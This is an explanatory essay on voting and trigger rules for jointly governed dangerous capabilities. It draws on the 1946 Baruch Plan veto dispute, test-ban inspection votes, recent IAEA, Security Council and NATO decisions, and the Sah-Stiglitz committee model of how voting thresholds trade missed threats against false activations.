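# Decision rules for jointly owned dangerous capabilities: veto, majority or automatic triggers

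## What joint owners of a dangerous capability have to decide

A jointly owned capability is a dangerous facility, weapon or system that states hold and govern together. Every state or body with a say in decisions about it is a member. The members need a decision rule, which determines whether they act, based on their votes or on measured facts. Governments have argued over such rules since the start of the nuclear age. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that in 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own the plants that could make atomic weapons, with penalties that no state could veto, and that the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto.

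Suppose that five states, A to E, own a system that can destroy a target anywhere in the world. Its sensors report that a site in a sixth country is preparing to launch a missile at one of them. The report may be right, or the sensors may have picked up a satellite launch, or a fire, or nothing at all. The owners have several things to decide:

- whether to inspect, by sending people or instruments to look at the site;
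- whether to find a violation, that is, to conclude formally that the sixth country has broken its obligations;
- whether to act against the site, and how;
- whether to stop an action that has already begun;
- whether to change the rules, for instance to admit another owner or to alter the number of votes that a strike requires.

The owners do not have to use one rule for all of these decisions. They could let any one of them order an inspection, but require three to agree on a finding and four to approve a strike, which any one of them could then call off. They have good reason to make a strike harder to approve than an inspection, because an unnecessary strike kills people and may start a war, while an unnecessary inspection wastes a few days and annoys the sixth country.

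### Three families of rule

When members vote, the threshold is the number k of the n members who must agree before the group acts. Unanimity sets k = n, so all five owners must agree. This gives each of them a veto, the power to block a decision that otherwise has enough votes. A group can also give vetoes to only a few members. Unanimity reassures states that are wary of joining, since nobody can use the system against their will. Its well-known weakness is paralysis, when the group cannot act because too few members agree. For example, B may stop the other four from acting because it has a trade deal with the sixth country or simply distrusts the sensors.

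Under majority rule, three of the five votes are enough, so B alone can no longer block the others. But if A, B and C form a lasting bloc, they can capture the capability, meaning control it for their own ends, even though D and E helped to pay for it. A supermajority, meaning a threshold above half and below unanimity, makes capture harder but paralysis more likely. At four of five, the bloc needs another vote, and any two members can block. Weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, changes these risks again. If A has three votes and the others have one each, A needs only one partner for a majority of the seven. The best threshold depends on how often members misjudge a threat and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and there are ways to calculate it.

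The owners could also agree on an automatic trigger, a condition fixed in advance that sets off action without a further vote. They might agree, for example, that the system fires whenever two independent sensors report a launch towards a member. No reluctant member can then delay the response, and no bloc can choose the target on the day. The danger is error, either a false activation, when the group acts but should not have, or a missed threat, when it should have acted but did not. Making the trigger more sensitive reduces missed threats but increases false activations. Voting bodies make both mistakes too, and can miss a threat through paralysis, but with a trigger nobody looks at the evidence again before the system fires. The members also still have to vote on the condition itself, and a bloc that controls that vote has captured the system before any threat appears.

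Two further terms, default and custody, apply to all of these rules. The default is what happens if the members decide nothing. Usually no action is taken, so absent and undecided members in effect help those who oppose action. Under a reversed default, action proceeds unless enough members vote to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, for example, an inspection that one state demands goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote against it within 12 hours. Custody is physical possession of the capability, not the right to vote on it. If the launchers are on A's territory and A's soldiers operate them, a strike approved by four votes still needs A's cooperation, and A may be able to launch even if four members vote against it.

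In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) surveyed the major voting systems and judged all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this more to the difficulty of designing a system that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects its members' legitimate interests than to great-power politics. Joint owners can reduce part of that difficulty by using more than one rule.

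### Different rules for different decisions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, splits up its decisions in a way that joint owners of a weapon could copy. Its members would jointly govern a monitoring network and a body of inspectors, rather than a weapon. A council of 51 states would make the decisions on inspecting a suspected test site (CTBTO, 2023).

| Decision | Votes needed, of 51 | Time limit | If the vote falls short |
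|---|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 to approve | 96 hours | No inspection |
| Continue after the first progress report | 26 to halt it | 72 hours | The inspection continues |
| Drill at the site | 26 to approve | 72 hours | No drilling |
| Extend beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 to approve | 72 hours | No extension |
| End early, on the inspectors' advice | 34 to reject the advice | 72 hours | The inspection ends |

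An inspection needs the council's approval to start, but it then continues unless the council votes to stop it. Twenty-two council members can prevent an inspection from starting by voting no or staying away, but halting one already under way takes 26 votes. If the inspectors themselves want to leave, only 18 members need to go along with them. To save time, the treaty has staff begin preparing as soon as a request meets the formal requirements, without waiting for the vote, and the team must reach the country within six days of the council's receiving the request. The state that asked for the inspection and the state under suspicion may both join the discussion but may not vote.

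Findings and penalties follow different rules. The council considers whether a violation has occurred, and it generally decides matters of substance by two thirds of all members, or 34 votes. A conference of all the member states is mainly responsible for measures against a violator, and it must seek consensus for 24 hours before it can decide by two thirds of those present and voting. These rules have not been used in practice, because no council has yet had to handle a real request.

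Two votes on Iran in September 2026 show how a finding and its follow-up can fall under different decision rules. The first was in Vienna, on the 35-nation board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Under the IAEA's statute, the board decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting. On 9 September it reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026); Russia, China and Niger voted against.

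The Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The United Nations' *Chapter V*, the part of the UN Charter that deals with the council, requires nine votes for any decision. Except on procedural matters, those nine must include the concurring votes of the permanent members, so any one of the five can defeat a proposal by voting against it. Before 1966 the council had eleven members, and a decision needed seven votes. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* records the change to the current numbers, which took legal force in August 1965.

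On 17 September, eight days after the vote in Vienna, the council considered a US draft to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. Somalia and Pakistan abstained, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). The draft failed with the support of 73% of the council, while 66% of the board had been enough in Vienna. Russia and China had also opposed the Vienna text and were outvoted, but on the council either of them could have blocked the draft alone. The veto applied even though the draft only concerned a monitoring panel and would not have authorised force or new sanctions.

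A state can more easily dismiss a finding that was adopted by a divided vote. Iran's mission to the agency dismissed the resolution as political and stressed that the board had adopted it without consensus. Findings can also have consequences outside the body that makes them. The board had adopted the finding of non-compliance behind this report on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The timing does not prove that the finding led to the bombing, but members who expect such consequences may fight over a finding as hard as they would over a strike.

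The rule for amending the agreement deserves more attention than it usually gets, because owners can use it to change every other rule. Suppose the five owners require unanimity for a strike but let three members amend the agreement. Three owners who want a strike can lower the threshold to three and then launch it over the objections of the other two. If amendments need all five, the veto is secure, but any owner who benefits from a mistake in the original agreement can block its correction. The UN Charter protects the vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members in this way. According to the United Nations handbook, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members, so none of the five can lose its veto without agreeing to it.

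### Time and reversibility

The IAEA's board took fifteen months to report Iran after finding it in non-compliance. The test-ban treaty gives its council four days to decide on an inspection. Missile defence has to work in minutes, yet NATO, which runs the best-known shared system, does not vote. It has decided by consensus since it was founded in 1949, which means that members consult until they reach a decision they can all accept.

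On 4 March 2026 NATO's defences destroyed a ballistic missile on its way to Turkey. Detection to destruction took less than ten minutes, according to a military spokesman quoted in Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week’s Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey*. The alliance's council met the next day and condemned Iran for the attack (NATO, 2026). Member states had consented to such interceptions long before, through an air and missile defence policy that permanently assigns the alliance the authority to defend them and has the military command use it when a threat appears (NATO, 2025). This falls short of an automatic trigger, because the policy requires a decision between detection and engagement, which officers make and governments hear about afterwards.

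Iran denied launching the missile, but the defenders could shoot it down within those ten minutes without settling who had fired it. That finding could wait a day. Custody was also separate from command. Open-source reports suggest that a US Navy destroyer fired the interceptor, which NATO has not confirmed. If the reports are right, one member's crew held the weapon and used it under the authority of all members to protect another.

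Delegation of this kind saves time but also moves risk. In July 2026 NATO agreed to turn its air policing mission over the Baltic states into an air defence mission. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) welcomed the change for its faster response times. Previously, whether a pilot could fire was a political decision for national capitals. The defence newsletter Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that this authority now passes to NATO's supreme commander in Europe and down the chain of command to the pilot, although countries may still place restrictions on their own aircraft. It adds that the alliance's command, rather than a single capital, becomes responsible for a misidentification. The mission had opened fire only twice in 22 years, both times on stray drones in the spring of 2026, so there is very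 little experience from which to estimate how often the new rule will go wrong.

Whether the risk of an error justifies delay depends largely on whether the members could undo the error. They can send inspectors home, but they can't undo the destruction of a launch site or the loss of trust with the country that owned it. A right to stop an action helps only if the action lasts longer than the members need to meet. The test-ban council can review an inspection because the work goes on for weeks, but owners who need an hour to assemble can't recall a missile that lands in twenty minutes. Waiting can also do irreversible harm if the threat arrives in the meantime.

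Warning times vary just as widely among shared defence systems, the jointly owned systems that detect and counter threats to everyone, such as asteroids, epidemics or dangerous AI. Astronomers may spot an asteroid years before it would strike, which leaves time for several votes with new measurements between them. In the case of the five owners, if the site needs another six months to prepare its missile, they have time to inspect it, and requiring four or five votes before a strike does little harm. If the missile is minutes from launch, the same requirement may amount to a decision to do nothing, while an automatic trigger that destroys the site may mistakenly kill the crew of a satellite station. The owners might do better to have the trigger take a milder action, such as shooting the missile down in flight, and to keep requiring votes for a strike on the site. This gives up the chance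 to prevent the launch, but it limits the harm from a false activation to a lost interceptor and some falling debris, unless the object turns out to be an airliner.

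## The 1946 dispute over the veto in atomic control

In 1946 governments were seriously considering joint ownership of the plants able to make atomic bombs, through an international authority, and they argued over its decision rules. They disagreed about how much warning a violation would give and who could block the response. That January, the UN General Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, with a seat for each of the eleven states then on the Security Council and one for Canada. Under the rules in its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the commission could decide by a majority of its members. But it could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the five permanent members had vetoes.

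### Ownership without enforcement

Two groups produced the American proposal. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a government committee, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power agency), led the Board of Consultants that advised it. The board set out its plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

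*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the supply of uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants. According to Atomic Archive's text of the report, once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, stocks of bomb material or the plants that could produce them.

The board preferred ownership to inspection because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so an inspector who visits a national plant has to judge what its owner intends. If only the Authority may run such plants, any national plant is illegal whatever its stated purpose, and no one has to judge intent. The board called such a plant a "plain and simple danger signal" (text reproduced by Atomic Archive) and thought interference with an international plant an equally clear sign. A finding of violation would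 then rest on something anyone could observe, which is the kind of condition an automatic trigger needs.

The board wrote that either sign would call for preventive action or countermeasures, but it did not specify the action or how anyone would decide on it. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, told the board at the outset to leave sanctions to the Security Council. One consultant thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on such a political subject. In private they expected a violation to lead to war. One of them imagined a country called Ruritania, whose ruler sends soldiers to expel the Authority's multinational staff and seize a factory. Ruritania would still need about a year to build a bomb. In the meantime the other members would go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft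 would attack the factory first.

The board estimated that a violator would need roughly a year to make enough weapons to pose a significant threat, and considered this adequate warning. It also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. It wrote that a seizure would leave other nations able to act "either alone or in concert". Since it proposed no vote on the matter, each state would in effect have decided for itself whether to respond.

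### Baruch's penalties and the argument from time

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the commission. Baruch's advisers thought the board had designed little more than a warning device. Lilienthal conceded this, but replied that nobody could have absolute security. Acheson's committee and the board unanimously opposed adding sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time. Baruch nevertheless won Truman's approval for penalties and for a ban on vetoing them. When Baruch later consulted the military chiefs, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Carl Spaatz supported them. According to Wu, the chiefs' views played no part in the decision.

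The ban on the veto reversed American policy. A year earlier, the United States had insisted on a veto in the UN Charter because it would not let others order its forces into war without its consent.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. The speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
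- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
- creating or operating a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one.

Baruch said that no state should be able to use a veto to protect those who broke their promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destruction. His main argument was that there would be too little time for a long discussion of what to do about a violation. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

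The board had also thought in terms of a year, but it counted the time to a threatening stock of bombs, while Baruch counted the time to the first one. Baruch gave some support to the board's measure when he remarked that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. In private discussions he put the warning at anywhere from three months to a year. Wu could not establish where the three-month figure came from.

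Even three months is a long time for a council to vote, compared with the four days the test-ban council would have. Debate would still have done harm in 1946, because states need months to prepare for war and a violator could use the same months to fortify the plant. But a longer warning does not stop a state with a veto from blocking action. If Baruch's concern was delay, a deadline for the vote or an automatic trigger would have addressed it more directly than a ban on the veto. The better argument for the ban was that if a permanent member or its ally were accused of a violation, that member could otherwise veto any action.

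### What rule Baruch actually proposed

Baruch told the commission that the world needed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. This sounds like an automatic trigger. The American delegation set out the details in the third of its memoranda to the commission, and there it proposed something much more conventional. As Wu describes the memorandum, the delegation divided decisions into three groups:

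- The Authority would make and carry out administrative decisions itself.
- The Authority would also decide on breaches that did not seriously threaten peace. The Security Council could enforce these decisions as procedural matters, to which the veto did not apply anyway.
- The council would decide how to respond to serious violations, by a vote in which no permanent member had a veto.

The treaty would have defined the violations and penalties beforehand, so the council would not have had to devise them in a crisis, but a majority of states would still have had to agree to act. If the Charter's usual count had applied, a decision would have needed seven of the council's eleven votes, slightly more than a simple majority. Any five members could have prevented punishment by voting against it or staying away. The plan was therefore much closer to majority rule than to an automatic trigger.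 States could have re-examined the evidence before starting a war, but they could also have hesitated, which might have delayed or prevented punishment.

The delegation argued that this left the UN's principle of unanimity intact, because states would join freely and the arrangement would cover only atomic energy.

### Acheson's objection

Under Secretary Acheson thought that Baruch had led the United States into a dead end. On 2 November 1946 he spent three hours explaining why to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the UN. According to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, then top secret, Acheson said that no sanction is automatic and that no marshal or sheriff can enforce the law against a state. Some people offered control of the drug trade as a model for atomic control, but drug violators were individuals whom governments could punish, whereas the violators of atomic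 control would be the governments themselves.

Acheson then considered what would happen if the Soviet Union, rather than a small power, broke the treaty, which was the case that worried Americans. The other states would divide almost at once into two blocs. The Soviet Union would dominate Eastern Europe, India and probably China, and the United States would dominate Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America. The blocs would be roughly balanced, and the result would be war. Acheson pointed out that the world was already in this position without a treaty. The UN Charter provided for forces to keep the peace, but they would be useless against a major power.

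Any decision rule for punishing a great power, whether a vote or an automatic trigger, is open to the objection that each government could still refuse to send its troops, whatever the council voted or the treaty prescribed. Neither the board nor Baruch gave the Authority an army, and the board had ruled out an international stock of bombs, so the states kept custody of the forces that would carry out the punishment.

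The objection is weaker for a small country with no powerful friend, because seven votes might well have produced effective action against it. But such a country would rarely have had a permanent member willing to veto for it, so banning the veto would have changed little. The ban would have mattered most for violators between these extremes, such as a small ally of a great power, or for penalties short of war. Acheson accepted that the treaty needed some system of enforcement and warned only against relying on it too heavily.

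By then some of Baruch's staff were looking for a way to end the dispute. Acheson told Ross that Herbert Swope, one of Baruch's associates, was "sick of it". The staff hoped to use Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs. The third memorandum had already suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include certain preparations for one. Under such a definition, seizing a plant could have justified a military response without a vote in the council.

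This would have lowered the threshold for action from seven votes of eleven to one. Any state that believed it had seen a violation could have acted, and no other state could have vetoed its decision. Such a rule makes paralysis much less likely but false activation more likely, because the most suspicious or aggressive government decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. Baruch's staff wanted to go further and read the article as creating an obligation as well as a right. An obligation to fight would have been closer to an automatic trigger, although each government would still have judged whether the condition had been met. Acheson did not think the idea very important, but it led back to the board's original position, in which a seizure warns the other states, which then do what they think necessary.

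### Gromyko's case for unanimity

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, began with the legal case for the veto. The Charter gave the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and required its permanent members to agree. In July 1946 he called it "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine that principle. Atomic weapons were the gravest security question of the day, so an exception for them would have removed much of the protection the veto was supposed to provide. Wu quotes the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who accepted that the proposal left the Charter's veto legally untouched but thought it signaled to Moscow that the United States had decided "to attack the underlying basis of postwar settlements".

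The legal argument reflected a concern about being outvoted. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report from March 1947, says Gromyko told the council that the control body would contain a majority that might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill. The council's membership supports his point. In early 1947 its members were Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, China, Colombia, France, Poland, Syria, the Soviet Union and the United States. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have needed four other members to withhold their votes to stop a decision that required seven, and it could rely only on Poland.

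Acheson's conversation with Ross adds to this evidence. In early November, Acheson had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch's position, and he doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he expected in the commission. Eight weeks later Baruch got all ten, including Britain's. Britain may have changed its mind, but a Soviet diplomat could reasonably have concluded that even governments with reservations would side with Washington in the end.

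Baruch's list of violations would have given a permanent minority reason to worry because, as Wu notes, it covered almost every possible breach of the arrangement, not only building a bomb. If Soviet officials had kept inspectors out of a factory, or quarrelled with the Authority over the terms of a licence, a majority could have called this wilful interference and voted for penalties up to and including war. The Soviet Union feared capture, in the sense used for the five owners of a strike system. Everyone would have owned the Authority, but a bloc led by one member would have decided how to use it.

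The timing of the American plan increased the risk for the Soviet Union, which would have had to accept foreign managers and punishment by majority vote while its main rival still had the only atomic arsenal. Control would have come in stages, and the United States would have kept its bombs until a late stage that it never specified. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The United States tested an atomic weapon at Bikini that July, less than a month after Baruch's speech.

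The record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947) shows that in February 1947 Gromyko accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first, with detailed controls to follow. The American side reasonably answered that nothing in the Soviet proposal guaranteed an agreement on controls, and Soviet negotiators admitted this. The United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could verify.

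The commission's majority also argued that a state which had voluntarily signed the treaty should not then be able to exempt itself from the consequences. The system would take effect only when the UN members necessary to its success had ratified the treaty. These surely included the Soviet Union, so Moscow could have prevented the whole arrangement by not joining. The majority's argument is reasonable where members can foresee what they are agreeing to, but less persuasive where they sign once and a hostile majority then interprets the rules for decades. Gromyko never explained how the system could restrain a permanent member that seized a plant and then vetoed every response. When Baruch remarked that only would-be violators wanted a veto, the Soviet representative called such statements "light-minded".

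### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, when several members would leave the commission. The commission's working committee had agreed on most of a draft report but not on the paragraphs about the veto. Its covering letter specifically noted that members still disagreed about the words "by veto or otherwise". Some delegations had been seeking language that would have the same effect without using the word "veto".

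The Dutch representative suggested a separate vote on the disputed clauses, which would have shown how far everyone agreed on the rest, but did not press for one. On 30 December, the commission adopted the whole text by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman took the result as a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. Poland's representative, however, said his country had not opposed the plan because it valued the work already done, but it thought that a plan without the agreement of all five great powers lacked an essential requirement.

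The commission's First Report is dated 31 December 1946. Wu's chronology mistakenly puts it a year later, which makes the order of events in 1947 hard to follow.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission made two recommendations on the veto. The first was that the Security Council's unanimity rule should have "no relation" to the control agency's own work, and that no government should be able to use a veto or any other means to obstruct control or inspection. The second was that, once the treaty had defined the crimes and penalties, there should be "no legal right, by 'veto' or otherwise" protecting a wilful violator from the consequences. The commission also noted that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51, so the idea that Baruch's staff had taken up remained in the final text.

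The commission's rule specified what could not block a punishment, but the commission did not recommend what should trigger one, how many votes it should need, or who would carry it out. It wanted "swift and certain" procedures for establishing violations, and the agency was to report serious cases at once to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council.

### The Soviet amendment of 1947

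Members disagreed more about one of the two veto recommendations than the other. In the debate before the vote, Gromyko called it "indisputable" that the inspection bodies should work by their own rules, including majority decisions "in appropriate cases". Kihss noted that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had already accepted this for day-to-day operations. Early in 1947 the Soviet Union included the same formula in its proposed amendments to the First Report. The UN's *General findings (Part II, C) and recommendations (Part III)* (1947) placed these amendments before the working committee that March.

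| Decision | American proposal | Soviet position, early 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine control and inspection | The agency decides, no veto | The agency decides, by majority "in appropriate cases" |
| Punishing a serious violation | Security Council vote, no veto | Security Council vote, with the veto |
| Getting rid of existing bombs | At a later stage, once safeguards work | First, under a separate treaty |

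Bechhoefer thought the United States missed a chance here by not asking which cases were appropriate. Asking would have moved the discussion from the veto to the powers of the control agency, which he considered a far less sensitive subject, and made the Soviet side reveal more of its own plan. According to Wu, Baruch would accept nothing less than the original proposal.

However, Baruch cannot have turned down the amendment, because his last day in office was 4 January 1947, according to the editor's note to Truman's letter. The criticism applies better to December, when Gromyko made the same offer in the commission's debate and Baruch simply moved adoption of the report. If a chance was missed after that, Baruch's successors were responsible.

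A bargain was conceivable in which the agency could send inspectors by majority vote, the veto still applied to punishment, and states that felt threatened could still invoke Article 51. Members would have had the warning that the board wanted without having to let a rival bloc vote them into a war. The test-ban treaty later separated its decisions in a similar way.

But "in appropriate cases" might have covered very little. In the same weeks Gromyko was warning against one-sided majorities in the control body and rejecting any authority that could interfere in a country's economic life. The two positions are compatible only if the agency has narrow powers, so that a majority can decide when inspectors travel but the agency cannot own or manage a Soviet plant. The American plan depended on agency ownership. Acheson told Ross that inspection without international operation was worthless, because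 inspectors would discover a diversion of material too late to stop it. If the negotiators had settled the veto question, they would probably still have disagreed about whether the agency should own and operate plants.

### Moscow's aims and the causes of failure

Documents from Stalin's personal files help show how serious the Soviet offers were. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October 1946 that its position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding permanent control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

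The concession was therefore partly a reply to criticism. It may still have been sincere, since governments often make real concessions when their position looks bad. But Molotov placed the new bodies under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and the cables are mostly about the wording of resolutions. The Wilson Center concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Until it succeeded, he wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its atomic monopoly.

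Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American ones. This late recollection comes from a man with an interest in presenting Soviet diplomacy as realistic, and it gives his judgement of Stalin's thinking rather than reporting an order. But it fits the known facts. Effective inspection would have exposed the Soviet programme, so Stalin had reason to resist it under any voting rule.

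American behaviour does not suggest much readiness to bargain either. Bechhoefer observed that by January 1947 the United States had demobilised so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left it "naked". He thought this might explain why the United States never specified when it would destroy its bombs. The dispute over destroying the bombs continued, and in one discussion in 1947 the commission's members could not agree on what "destruction" of a weapon meant.

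The veto was a real obstacle to agreement but probably not the decisive one. If Baruch had dropped the ban on the veto in December 1946, or Stalin had accepted it, the two governments would still have disagreed about who should run the plants and whether disarmament or control came first. But Baruch's insistence on the ban took up months of negotiation on how to punish great powers, a problem Acheson considered insoluble, and let the Soviet Union reject the plan on a point where it could appeal to the Charter. As Bechhoefer put it, Moscow could oppose the American proposals "for the wrong reason". The dispute over voting rules also made it easier for both governments to avoid saying whether they would give up the bomb on any terms.

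The Department of Energy considers the plan to have failed by early 1947, although the commission kept meeting. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council, and the following year it tested its own atomic bomb.

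## How to calculate the number of members who must agree

The governments of 1946 argued about the veto because they did not trust one another. Even owners who trust each other completely must choose a threshold, since any of them can misread the evidence. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how the threshold affects the mistakes a group makes. They designed their model for committees that approve investment projects, but it fits a vote on a strike just as well.

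### The committee model

Each of the n members judges the evidence separately and votes yes or no. A member approves a justified action with probability p1 and an unjustified one with probability p2. Members have some ability to tell the two apart, so p1 is higher than p2, but they are not perfect. The group acts if at least k members approve. If each member approves with probability p, the group acts with probability

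H(p) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The formula adds up the chances of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. The group misses a real threat with probability 1 − H(p1), and it acts on a false report with probability H(p2).

Suppose each of the five owners, A to E, would approve 90% of justified strikes and 10% of unjustified ones, so p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1.

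| Votes needed, of 5 | Real threats missed | False reports acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

One owner deciding alone would activate the capability in 10% of cases where there is no threat and miss 10% of real threats. Requiring three votes out of five reduces both error rates to below 1%. Requiring all five votes almost eliminates false activations, but the group then misses real threats four times as often as a single owner would. If any one owner can activate the capability, the group almost never misses a real threat, but false activations are four times as frequent as with a single owner.

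### Finding the best threshold

The best row of the table depends on how common real threats are and how much each mistake costs. Let α be the chance, before anyone votes, that the threat is real. Let z1 be the gain from a rightful action, which the group loses if it misses the threat, and z2 the loss from a false activation. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one number:

β = (1 − α) × z2 / (α × z1)

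When β is 1, acting on every report without any scrutiny would do as much harm as good. A higher β calls for more caution. The best threshold is the smallest k for which

(p1/p2)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))^(n − k) ≥ β.

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the decision only when exactly k members approve, so the owners have to ask whether they would want to act on k yes votes and n − k no votes. The left side of the formula measures how many times more likely that split is if the threat is real than if it is not. In the example, each yes vote multiplies the odds of a real threat by nine and each no vote divides them by nine, so the left side is 1/729 for one yes vote, 1/9 for two, 9 for three, 729 for four and 59,049 for five.

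If 1% of the reports that reach a vote are true, the results are as follows.

| Cost of the two errors | β | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both cost the same | 99 | 4 of 5 |
| A missed threat is 1,000 times worse | 0.099 | 2 of 5 |
| A false activation is 100 times worse | 9,900 | 5 of 5 |

When missing a real threat and acting on a false report are equally harmful, the best threshold is four votes rather than a bare majority of three, because false reports are so much more common than true ones. A bare majority makes each error less than 1% of the time, but out of 10,000 reports, 100 would be true and 9,900 false. With a threshold of three, the owners would miss about one real threat and act on about 85 false reports, for a total of 86 mistakes. With four, they would miss about eight and act on about five, for a total of 13. With five, they would miss 41 and act on almost none.

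Owners who disagree about how bad each kind of error is may still agree on a threshold. At α = 1%, four votes remain best as long as a false activation is between one eleventh and about seven times as bad as a missed threat. The second case in the table is closer to a boundary, because three votes would be best if a missed threat were less than 891 times as bad as a false activation.

If a false activation is more than about 600 times worse than a missed threat, the owners should not strike, even on a unanimous vote, until they have better evidence. If a site inspection raises the chance of a real threat from 1% to 50%, four votes are enough even if a false activation is 100 times worse than a missed threat. The formula therefore supports using different thresholds for inspections and strikes.

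Fixed percentages such as two thirds have less support. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best threshold rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. When members make both errors equally often, every two new members add one vote to the threshold. In the example with equal costs, the owners need three more yes votes than no votes, whatever the size of the group: 4 of 5, 5 of 7 or 52 of 101. An 80% rule that suits five owners would be far too strict for a hundred.

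The threshold also depends on how reliably the members judge. If each member were right 99% of the time, three votes would do as well as four. If they approved 30% of unjustified strikes instead of 10%, all five would have to agree. In practice these probabilities are hard to estimate, because a system that has rarely or never fired provides few cases for measuring its members' judgement.

*The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* (Koh, 2004) lets an organisation choose its size and its members' standard of proof as well as the number who must agree. If each extra member costs money, the best design is unanimity when approving everything would lose money on average, and approval by any one member when it would make money. Joint owners can rarely use this result, because states get seats by owning a share, whether or not an extra opinion is worth its cost, and each state decides for itself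 how much proof it wants.

### Shared sensors

The table assumes that members make mistakes independently. Joint owners often don't, because they use the same sensor data, rely on one member's intelligence service or follow a powerful ally's lead. A false alarm in a shared warning system would reach all of them at once.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault convinces all five owners that there is an attack, whether or not there is one, and that they otherwise judge independently. The rate of false activation under unanimity then rises from 0.001% to 1%. With a threshold of four votes, it is 1.05%. Requiring the fifth vote therefore provides almost no extra protection against false activation, but it still raises the rate of missed threats from 8% to 41%. A shared fault that hid real attacks would similarly set a minimum rate of missed threats, however few votes the owners required.

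The fault also changes what a unanimous vote means. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, which freed the accused if every judge voted to convict. Dewan explains the rule as a defence against capture. A ruler who controls the court can make every judge convict regardless of guilt, so a unanimous verdict may show only that the ruler controls the judges. A single dissenting vote suggests that the judges were free to decide.

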